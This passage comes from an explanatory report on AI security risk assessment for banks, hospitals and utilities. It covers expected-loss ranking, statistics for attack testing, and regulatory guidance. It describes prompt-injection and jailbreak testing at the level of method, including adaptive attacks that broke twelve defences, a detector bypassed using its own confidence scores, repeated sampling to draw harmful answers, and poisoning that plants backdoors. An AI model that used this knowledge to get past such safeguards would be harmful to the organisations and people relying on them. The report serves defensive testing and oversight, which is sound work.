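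Differences between scores can be misleading too. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz scored hidden instructions in emails to their test chatbot at 20. After adding defences, they lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2, which halved the score to 10, although the attack success rate in their test had fallen by about four-fifths. They acknowledge that the ratings rely heavily on judgement and that analysts may disagree.

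Nobody has reliable frequencies for most attacks on AI components, so dollar figures are guesses, just as ratings are, and a single figure looks more precise than a rating. The assessor can give ranges instead. If the insider attack has a 0.2% to 5% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $20 million to $100 million, the expected annual loss is between $40,000 and $5 million. The range for inflated incomes might be $40,000 to $80,000. These ranges overlap, so the bank can't be certain which expected loss is larger, but they show that only the insider attack could plausibly cost millions, which the score of 10 for both does not.

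In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that early assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure sectors had not fully measured both the likelihood of harm and its magnitude. Without likelihoods, there is no basis for deciding which possible harms to prioritize. In September 2026, New York's financial regulator issued a letter about the cybersecurity risk assessments it requires from financial firms. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026), the regulator had found inconsistent methods and a failure to account for interconnected risks.

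Likelihoods also change when attackers respond to defences. If the bank makes its fraud model harder to fool, a criminal group may target the document agent instead, raising that agent's risk even though the agent itself has not changed. After each major improvement to one component, the assessor should re-estimate the likelihood of attacks on the others.

### Where the money does the most good

The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on first. Suppose a bank has $100,000 to spend. It could halve an expected yearly loss of $1 million, which saves $500,000 a year. Or it could cut an expected yearly loss of $2 million by a tenth, which saves $200,000. The smaller risk should come first. If $E$ is the expected yearly loss, the measure to compare is

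$$\text{risk reduction per dollar} = \frac{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}}{\text{cost of the work}}$$

which is 5 for the first project and 2 for the second.

The previous section's lending cap shows how to estimate this for a particular check. Basing the cap on a tax record instead of the agent's income figure prevented eight bad loans in 200 attempts. If each bad loan costs $20,000 and the 200 attempts take place over a year, the change prevents $160,000 in losses. If connecting the two systems costs $40,000, that is $4 of losses prevented per dollar spent in the first year. Testing the credit model more thoroughly would not reveal this saving, because the change is outside the model.

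Two projects together can save less than the sum of what each would save alone. If two independent measures each halve the chance of harm from the same attack, the first cuts an expected loss of $1 million by $500,000, and the second cuts it by only another $250,000. The bank should therefore recalculate the list after each project.

Choosing the project with the highest ratio of savings to cost can also waste part of a fixed budget. For example, a bank might have $100,000 to spend and two projects to choose from. The first costs $60,000 and saves $300,000, a ratio of 5. The second costs the full $100,000 and saves $400,000, a ratio of 4. If the bank has no good use for the $40,000 left over from the first project, the second is the better choice.

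### A minimum standard for irreversible harm

Ranking by risk reduction per dollar could leave a rare catastrophe at the bottom of the list every year. If a tampered summariser has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to 20 deaths before anyone notices, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 a year, and a hospital might always rank other projects higher.

One reply is that components that could cause irreversible harm should meet a minimum standard, whatever the expected value of that harm. An estimated probability of 0.1% for an event that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the hospital may have no chance to learn from the first occurrence. A hospital also can't compensate a patient who has died, whereas a bank can absorb many small fraud losses and reimburse its customers.

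Supporters of expected value can answer that the hospital should place a very high value on each life, and that money spent defending against an unlikely attack might have saved more patients elsewhere, for instance by paying for another nurse. That argument is strong when the probabilities are well known, but much weaker for attacks on AI components, because the decision then depends on the probability of an attack, which is the least reliable estimate.

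The two approaches can be combined. Let $x_i$ be the spending on component $i$, $E_i(x_i)$ its remaining expected loss and $B$ the budget. The organisation chooses its spending to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i E_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le B \quad \text{and} \quad x_j \ge m_j \text{ for every } j \in J$$

where $J$ is the set of components that could cause irreversible harm and $m_j$ is the cost of meeting the minimum standard for component $j$. The organisation pays for the minimum first and allocates the rest by risk reduction.

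The standard should describe safeguards that someone can inspect, since a limit such as "less than one chance in a million" would again rely on the unreliable estimate. It could require that any action by a component in $J$ that could cause irreversible harm first pass an independent check, that a named person can switch the component off, and that staff have practised working without it. The OCC's framework applies a related idea to monitoring, which, according to Morrison Foerster, covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

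A minimum standard becomes expensive if managers label every risk catastrophic, so the organisation should define $J$ narrowly. A hospital might include only death and permanent injury. If the cost of meeting the minimum standard alone exceeds the budget, the organisation can't afford to run all of these components with their current authority. Removing some of that authority is often the cheapest solution. For example, a utility could require an operator to approve each of the restoration planner's commands, and a bank could stop its document agent from changing payment details.

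### How shared suppliers change the order

Components that look moderately risky on their own can share a large risk. SR 26-2's principle of aggregate risk applies here, and Morrison Foerster list interdependencies among the further considerations in the OCC's framework. Suppose a bank's document agent, customer-service assistant and code assistant all use one company's base model. For each of them, $120,000 of the expected yearly loss comes from the chance that someone tampers with that model. The bank can list this loss under each component or give the base model its own entry:

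| Entry (illustrative) | Listed by component | Base model listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Document agent | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Customer-service assistant | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Code assistant | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Shared base model | not listed | $360,000 |

The total is $790,000 either way, but the largest entry is now the base model, which didn't appear on the first list at all.

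The change also affects which projects look worthwhile. Suppose that testing each new version of the base model before any component uses it would cost $90,000 a year and catch half of all tampering. The testing would save $60,000 for the document agent alone, so the agent's team would reject it. It would save $180,000 across all three components, twice its cost.

These figures assume that the losses add up. Suppose each component's $120,000 represents a 1% yearly chance of losing $12 million. Three separate losses would come to $36 million. But if all three components fail at once, the total might reach $50 million, because the same few staff have to run every manual fallback. The expected yearly loss from the shared model would then be $500,000 instead of $360,000.

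National Law Review warns that a vendor may change its base model without changing the contract. The entry for the base model should therefore list every component that uses it, so that the bank knows what to reassess after an update.

If each supplier has a 1% chance of a compromise, using a second supplier for one of the three components would leave the expected loss at $360,000, before any extra cost from simultaneous failures. It would save the bank most of that extra cost, which is up to $140,000 a year here, but the bank would have to assess another supplier.

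## Testing components and reading the results

A threat model lists attacks that might work, and someone has to try them to find out which ones do. Suppose the bank's document agent is near the top of the ranking, and the assessor wants to know whether a dishonest applicant could misuse it.

The tester first needs a harmful outcome specific enough that two people would agree on whether it occurred, such as "the bank pays out a loan on an income at least 20% too high" or "the phone number on another customer's account changes". "The agent behaves unsafely" is too vague.

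The tester should then have the attacker's access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels: full access to the model's parameters and internal states, queries that return a score for every possible output, and queries that return only the final output. An applicant has at most the third, while an insider at the supplier may have the first. Nasr and colleagues also give their attackers plenty of computing power, because a defence that fails after a day on rented machines isn't secure. The bank can run one test with the applicant's access and another in which the tester also knows the agent's prompt and defences. If the attack works only in the second test, the bank is relying on the prompt and defences staying secret, and an employee could leak them.

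Testers should run the component inside its workflow, with its usual tools, permissions and later checks, because the setting can greatly change the result. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no prompt-injection attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model was writing code. When it operated a desktop through the screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With extra safeguards, the figure was 57.1%.

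The tester should count what happens at every stage. An illustrative test with 300 altered payslips might give these results:

| Stage reached | Payslips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent records a false income | 60 | 20% |
| Credit model changes from decline to approve | 24 | 8% |
| Loan officer approves | 10 | 3.3% |
| Lending software pays out | 3 | 1% |

Reporting only the first row would exaggerate the danger, while reporting only the last would leave out that the agent fails one time in five, which matters if the bank later removes the loan officer. The tester should also run genuine payslips to measure ordinary errors, and attack a version without defences to confirm that the attacks can work.

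### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is a template written without seeing the defence. In an adaptive attack, the tester observes the result of each attempt and revises the next one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses this distinction to compare defences.

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had done well in their developers' tests. Some defences added protective instructions to the prompt, while others trained the model on known attacks, screened text with a separate detector, or relied on a signal hidden from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants, taken together, succeeded every time. For a component in the top tier, a bank should therefore pay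 for skilled human testers as well as automated testing.

An adaptive attack might only exploit quirks of the cases the tester used to develop it. To guard against this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, developed attacks on some of an agent's tasks and measured them on others. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model tested dates from October 2024, but the gap persists in newer work. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), one defence for web-browsing agents let through 15.9% of fixed attacks and 80.6% of adaptive ones.

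Some defences withstand attacks better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but extracted nothing in 15,000 attacks when ordinary software checked each answer before releasing it. The secrets in that experiment were planted in the prompt, so software could look for them. A similar check for a wrong diagnosis would be much harder to write. Xia's grid gate also weakened only moderately, approving 20% of unsafe requests under targeted attacks, compared with 11% under an attack designed for the ordinary gate.

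Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing versions of a component, because they are easy to run and repeat. Any failure shows a real weakness, but a component may pass every attack only because it was trained on the same list.

### What zero successes can rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

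$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A report of "0% attack success" from 20 trials is therefore compatible with an attack that works one time in seven.

The bound also depends on how many of the trials are independent. Xia reports no violations in 174 trials of Claude models facing false solar readings, with an upper bound of 2.1% (the calculation leaves a 2.5% chance of error rather than 5%). But the trials reuse 29 unsafe requests, each tested on three models with two attacks. If the result depended almost entirely on the request, there would be only 29 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 12%.

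The bound applies only to the kinds of attack that the tester tried, however many trials were run. If 3,000 attacks sent by email all fail, the tester still knows little about whether a payslip with hidden text would succeed.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt may not protect the bank from an attacker who can try again. With $k$ independent attempts,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

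If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries the same attack only 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

Repeating an identical request can eventually draw a harmful answer from a language model, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. Their stricter evaluator found no harmful answers in the baseline test, but when they sent each request 100 times, it judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. The bank's fraud model, by contrast, would normally give an identical payment the same score every time, so a tester has to vary the payment.

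The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every case is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results from CAISI, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's safety tests.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
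|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hijacking tasks, October 2024 model | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, 40 coding scenarios | 0.56% | 200 | 27 scenarios | 13 scenarios |

In each test, some cases gave way easily and others resisted almost every attempt. Let $p$ vary from case to case. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts on a randomly chosen case is then

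$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Suppose that nine-tenths of the bank's document types can't be exploited and that attacks on the rest work 10% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen type succeed only about 10% of the time. An attacker who picks a type at random for each attempt is back to 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction, and uses a probability distribution to describe how vulnerability varies between cases.

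Attempts can also depend on each other in the attacker's favour, because someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. But if a bank locks an account after five rejected documents, the attacker can't continue without another account. The tester should therefore report success after one attempt and after the number of attempts the workflow realistically allows.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

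The success rate also depends on the method used to judge each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. For attacks that translated requests into less widely used languages, the success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. With one model, many of the supposed successes were only translations of the request back into English. Nobody had checked either method against independent human labels, so either could be wrong.

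Judging errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 of them. Where possible, the tester should check the effect directly, such as whether the phone number in the account database changed or the simulated breaker closed. For drafted medical summaries, clinicians could compare a sample with the original records.

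An average can mix trivial and serious outcomes. CAISI's 57% covers five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. In the 500-run study of a medical reporting agent, most of the attacks that still worked after the redesign changed a diagnosis. Results also depend on the rules for valid inputs. FraudBench's constraints multiplied the number of usable altered loan applications. A test report should give each outcome its own row and state which inputs counted as valid.

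### The clinical security audit

Many hospitals have nobody who can run such tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* examines whether AI agents could do the work by making four measurements of a clinical model. The task had six versions, covering three model designs for diagnosing breast cancer and three for predicting death in intensive care. Each of three language models did every version three times, for a total of 54 runs.

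The agents combined their measurements into a Security Posture Score:

$$\text{SPS} = 100\left(0.35\,s_{\text{evasion}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{membership}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{calibration}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{boundary}}\right)$$

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first measures how well the model still ranks patients after a one-step attack on their data. The second measures resistance to membership inference. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The last measures how many small steps towards a patient from the opposite class it takes to change a decision. An overall score of 80 or more means "production", 65 to 80 means "conditional", and anything lower means "not recommended". The correct scores for the six models ranged from 55.60 to 90.41.

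Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had no failures in 18 runs each, but by the zero-success formula, that is still compatible with a failure rate of 15%. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11 of 18 runs (95% interval: 39% to 80%). In five of the seven failed runs, it stopped without submitting a file, and in another it submitted an empty one. In the remaining run, its four measurements were acceptable, but it added them incorrectly and reported 34.84 instead of about 57.

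The evaluators could spot that error because they already had the answer, which a hospital auditing a new model would not have. The hospital could recalculate the total with ordinary software and compare two agents' results, though both agents might misread the specification in the same way.

The agents implemented fixed attacks from step-by-step pseudocode, so the study shows that they can carry out a known procedure, not that they can find new weaknesses. The tests also leave out data poisoning and model copying. All six models use tables of patient data, so the results do not extend to the hospital's X-ray classifier.

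A more serious problem is that a model could score zero for evasion, meaning that an attack completely reversed its ranking of patients, and still reach 65 with perfect marks elsewhere, which is enough for "conditional". Calibration makes up a fifth of the total but doesn't measure resistance to attack. No one has independently validated the weights, which come from an earlier preprint by the same author. A hospital would learn more from the four separate results than from the total.

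### Models the buyer cannot open

Most organisations can't inspect the parameters of a vendor's model, but they can send it inputs. Nasr and colleagues included one proprietary product, Google's Model Armor detector, in their tests and bypassed it more than 90% of the time by using its confidence scores and decisions to guide their search for attacks. Testing a model this way can show that the tested version has a weakness, but it can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

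Testers can start with attacks that have worked on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked all 13 leading models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A bank should therefore test its vendor's model with attacks that have worked on more robust models.

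Suppliers' own test results can cover far more attempts than a customer could afford to run, but their usefulness varies. VentureBeat compared suppliers' safety documents and found that Anthropic had published injection test results for four kinds of use of Claude Opus 4.8, some with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one kind of use, and Google had published none for Gemini 3.x.

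Test results depend on the attacker and the safeguards used. For the Claude Opus 5 coding test, Anthropic used an attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage most criminals would not have. But the attacker had trained against earlier models, so one trained on Opus 5 might do better. Attacks succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios without extra detectors and in 4 with them. A bank that buys the model through another company needs to know whether that company's product includes those detectors.

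A contract can fill some of these gaps. The bank could ask for:

- permission to attack a test account, with enough queries for adaptive testing
- a fixed model version during the test, and notice before the version changes
- details of the vendor's safeguards, and logs of what they blocked
- access for an independent tester to material the vendor won't show customers
- a deadline for fixing serious findings, and a right to retest.

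These rights provide no evidence until someone uses them. If the vendor grants none of them, the bank can still test the surrounding workflow, where it controls the tools, limits and checks.

### Testing on replicas

Testers should run attacks on a replica, because a successful attack on the live system could cause real harm, such as blacking out a district. The replica should use the same software versions, permissions and limits as the real workflow, with fictional patients or accounts and no connection that could carry out a real action. CAISI, for example, gave its agent simulated tools and an isolated computing environment in place of a user's computer. Before the attack, the tester should replay ordinary cases to check that the replica behaves like the original. Afterwards, someone must keep the attack documents out of the archives used for training and retrieval.

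Utilities may be able to use a shared testbed called Stormbreaker, which the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office (CESER) announced in July 2026. CESER developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. Stormbreaker supports two kinds of experiment (CESER, 2026). In "configuration transfer", users change one or more parts of a setup, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed that CESER announced in April for models used in energy operations, planning and grid management.

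A utility could use the first method to give its control-room assistant two versions of a manual, one with a false transformer limit, and compare the advice. It could use the second to add simultaneous faults until the assistant recommended the wrong switch. Testers can use the testbed to examine both defensive uses of a model and what an adversary could do with one. The announcement gives no test results, and making a scenario harder does not reproduce an attacker who adapts, so a utility would still need to supply the attacks in its own threat model.

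Replicas rarely include tired staff or a full queue. The hospital can run exercises in which clinicians review fictional patient summaries, some of them corrupted, under normal time pressure.

### The cost of a defence

A defence that blocks every request would pass any attack test, so the tester also has to test it on ordinary requests. When Xia's gate read one smart meter, it approved 19% of unsafe requests under attack and rejected 11% of safe ones. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests but rejected 37% of safe ones, because each extra reading was another chance for meter error to push a reading past the limit.

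When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the real attacks detected. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 documents a day, of which 10 contain hidden instructions. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise about 209 alerts, only 9 of them real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take over 17 hours of staff time a day. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested could not have caught many of the successful attacks without flagging significantly more harmless text.

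The acceptable delay depends on the workflow. A second model that takes eight seconds to check a medical summary may be acceptable, but a model that slow can't be used for a payment that needs a score in under a second. The tester should measure the average delay and the longest delays at busy times.

A defence can also make a model less accurate on some cases without lowering its overall accuracy. One kind of adversarial training raised a credit model's accuracy but lowered the share of defaults it caught. The tester should therefore run the same ordinary cases before and after adding a defence, and report missed defaults, rejected customers and waiting times alongside the attack results.

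## What regulators ask for and when to reassess

Test results describe one version of a component on one date. To rely on them, an organisation needs what safety engineers call an assurance case, a written argument that connects the results to a claim about the workflow. It breaks the claim into parts, attaches evidence to each part and states which findings would defeat the claim.

### A worked assurance case

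One example of a claim about the hospital workflow that contains the record summariser is that no single altered record can cause staff to carry out a contraindicated order without a check against separate data. A contraindicated order is one that is unsafe for the patient, such as penicillin for someone allergic to it.

The claim does not require the language model to resist attacks. It assumes that someone has already altered a record and that the summary repeats the falsehood. Let $D(k)$ be the set of records that can change the result of check $k$. The claim holds only if no record belongs to all of these sets:

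$$\bigcap_k D(k) = \varnothing$$

Suppose the only check is prescribing software that compares each order with the allergy list. This protects the patient if a false letter misleads the summariser, but not if someone deletes the penicillin entry from the allergy list, because that record is in the only $D(k)$.

The hospital could have a pharmacist compare each order with a separate history of drug reactions. But if both checks look up the patient by hospital number, someone who changes that number in the registration record can make both read another patient's data, and the claim still fails. If a nurse also asks the patient about allergies before giving the drug, the answer does not depend on any stored record, so the claim holds for patients who can answer. For unconscious patients, the hospital must find another check or narrow the claim.

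The table sets out the rest of the case. All entries are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every order goes through the checks | A map of all ordering routes, and a month of orders matched with the check logs | One ward's older software sends orders straight to the pharmacy |
| No single record can mislead every check | A data-flow diagram, and a test on a replica that alters each record in turn | A nightly job rebuilds both allergy histories from the summariser's output |
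| The checks recognise the danger | Tests with known pairs of drugs and allergies, including brand names | The software ignores allergies that staff typed as free text |
| A failed check stops the order | A test with the allergy service switched off | The software treats no reply as "no allergies" |

The nightly job shows why test results need an argument connecting them to the claim. The prescribing software could block all 1,000 dangerous orders in a test because it compares orders with the list correctly. The claim would still be in doubt, because one false summary could corrupt the list.

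The claim is only that a check takes place. A doctor can still dismiss a correct warning, so the hospital would need separate evidence about how often staff override warnings and whether they are right to. An intruder with one clerk's password could also alter several records, so the hospital may want a stronger claim that covers everything a single account can change.

### Medical devices in the United States

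For connected medical devices, the main binding rule on security is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) quotes and explains it. The section applies to manufacturers who seek authorisation to sell a "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA considers a USB port enough to make a connection possible. The manufacturer must:

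- submit a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

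These duties fall on manufacturers, so a hospital has to obtain the results through its contract. If the record summariser does not legally count as a medical device, its vendor has no duties under section 524B.

Most of the 2026 document is guidance, and the FDA states that "should" means a recommendation. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA issued the February revision under a procedure for minor changes, to match its new quality-management regulation, which is binding.

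The FDA's guidance recommends a threat model that assumes an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Manufacturers should link each threat to a risk assessment and to the tests of its countermeasures, much as an assurance case does. They should also show how the device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, and submit penetration-test reports that describe the testers' independence and the methods, scope and duration of the testing. The FDA recommends rating how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability rather than estimating the probability of each attack, because it considers historical data an inadequate basis for such estimates.

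A separate draft from January 2025 deals directly with AI-enabled device software and does not appear to have been finalized. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the secondary B-list, for documents the FDA planned to publish only "as resources permit". A 2026 guide by the security firm Blue Goat Cyber still describes the document as a draft whose proposals are not current requirements.

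Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists the threats named in the draft, including data poisoning, model theft, adversarial inputs and data leakage. The FDA also proposes that manufacturers identify the dataset used to train any base model, explain how they obtained the model, and report differences between the version they tested and the one they release. A manufacturer that builds on a general language model may be unable to identify the dataset, because many developers do not disclose their training data.

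AAMI CR515:2025, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, gives manufacturers more detail on threats to machine learning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* explains that CR515 describes 15 types of threat and supplements SW96, a general standard for managing device security risks. The FDA has recognised CR515, but that doesn't make it compulsory.

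Non-binding documents can still affect which questions a manufacturer has to answer. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's questions about AI-specific security since the draft and CR515 appeared, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm gives no figures, and it sells advice to device companies.

### Infrastructure guidance from CISA and its partners

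Utilities face no comparable AI-specific duties in the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, which is voluntary. It sets out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task in operational technology, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and testing before use.
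4. Build oversight and failsafes into the AI and the systems around it.

CISA illustrates the second principle with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare. CISA also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The utility's control-room assistant could still help an operator find a procedure, but the operator should not use its answer to decide whether closing a switch is safe.

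Under the fourth principle, people remain responsible for safety. When a model changes control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or points at which a person must intervene. Operators should decide in advance when a process will return to conventional automation or manual control, and add the model's possible failures to their incident plans.

For example, the utility might stop using a load forecast that differs by more than 15% from separate measurements of the power entering the district. A threshold based on the model's confidence score would be much weaker, because an attacker who makes the forecast wrong might also raise that score.

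CISA advises operators to keep refining models with new operational data. This helps a forecaster follow real changes in demand, but each round of retraining also gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the model. CISA also acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT, so a utility can't simply certify its forecaster against one.

For US banks, SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework are also guidance.

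### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. These systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

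The article sets no maximum attack success rate. Its wording covers outsiders more clearly than insiders with legitimate access, so an assessor should not treat compliance as evidence that the bank's loan labellers can't corrupt its model.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. The table applies these rules to the three workflows, but the classifications are illustrative and depend on each component's intended purpose.

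| Component | Likely status | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | August 2028 |
| Record summariser | The same test applies, but it may not be a medical device | August 2028, if high-risk |
| Credit model | High-risk when it assesses individuals | December 2027 |
| Document agent | Depends on whether it forms part of the credit-assessment system | December 2027, if high-risk |
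| Fraud model | Outside the credit entry because of the fraud exception | None from that entry |
| Load forecaster, restoration planner and control-room assistant | High-risk if they are safety components in electricity supply | December 2027, if high-risk |

Annex III covers AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A bank that tested only what the Act classifies as high-risk would therefore not test the fraud model, the only bank component in Tier 1 of the illustrative ranking.

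In the utility, a component's legal status depends on whether it has a safety function or whether its failure would endanger people or property. The case for including the restoration planner is strongest. The forecaster is easier to overlook, but a false forecast can make the planner's steps unsafe.

### Changes that reopen an assessment

An assurance case needs an owner who receives notice of changes and can stop a release. The table shows which assumptions each change puts in doubt.

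| Change | Assumption in doubt | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The data contains no planted records or false labels | Data checks and attack tests |
| Vendor update | The tested version is the one in use | Attack tests, comparison with the old version, review of new features |
| New tool or permission | The most harmful possible action is still the same | Map, threat model, tier and permission tests |
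| New use | The consequences and later checks are still the same | The whole assessment |
| Incident | The attacker lacked the necessary access, or a check would work | Every assessment that relied on the failed assumption |

An incident in one component can mean that others need reassessment. If the incident shows that an outsider can edit the utility's manuals, the team must reassess every component that reads them.

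Attackers improve even when a component stays the same. The FDA recommends security testing after release at regular intervals that depend on the risk, for example once a year. A high-tier component may need another test sooner if someone publishes an attack that fits its threat model.

### Planned updates and security tests

Many changes to a medical device require another submission to the FDA, which is slow for a model that needs regular retraining. The FDA's final but non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes an optional alternative. The manufacturer submits a plan that sets out the intended modifications, explains how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and assesses their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission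 for each one.

According to National Law Review, the method covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and may need to include cybersecurity risk management. A plan to retrain the X-ray classifier on images from new scanners would not cover a new function that orders CT scans.

The FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance could leave a gap for models retrained on poisoned images. The FDA recommends less documentation for changes "unlikely to impact cybersecurity", including algorithm changes that don't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. This is reasonable for many ordinary software changes, but retraining on poisoned images can plant a backdoor without altering any of those things. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, but the manufacturer may not know that the images were poisoned.

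An organisation should therefore require security tests as well as accuracy tests before each update:

1. Trace the source of every addition to the training data, and compare a sample of labels with a separate record.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases. Someone should review the disagreements, especially if they cluster around one hospital, merchant or type of patient.
3. Repeat the attacks that worked on earlier versions. For a component in the top tier, use an adaptive attacker again.
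4. Repeat the altered-record tests from the assurance case.
5. Confirm that the file going into service is the one that passed the tests.
6. Release the update to a small share of cases first, and keep the old version ready.

The team should set the pass marks before it sees the results, and compare each version with both the original and the previous version. If the rule allows attack success to rise by one percentage point per update, the rate could go from 2% to 14% after 12 monthly updates, even though every update passed.

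A vendor may also change a hosted model without notice. To detect this, the bank can run a standard set of cases every day.

### Telling an attack from drift

Models often become less accurate as conditions diverge from their training data, which engineers call drift. A new scanner, a recession or a hot summer can cause it. An attack can produce the same decline in measured accuracy, and Hunton lists manipulation that causes "model performance drift" among the threats in the FDA's draft.

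The daily set of standard cases helps narrow down the cause. If the answers to these cases change without an approved release, someone has changed the model, its instructions or its settings. If they stay the same while live results change, the inputs have probably changed. The team can then check the inputs against a separate source. For example, if a district's meter readings fall but the measured power flowing into it does not, demand probably has not fallen.

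Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team should run each standard case several times and compare the rates. This test still won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the cases contains its trigger.

Monitoring totals is better at finding broad changes than targeted attacks. CISA suggests statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. Suppose the hospital's classifier examines 400 X-rays a day and normally flags 15% of them. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

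$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard deviations would ignore any rate between 9.6% and 20.4%. An attacker who suppressed two flags a day would lower the rate from 15% to only 14.5%.

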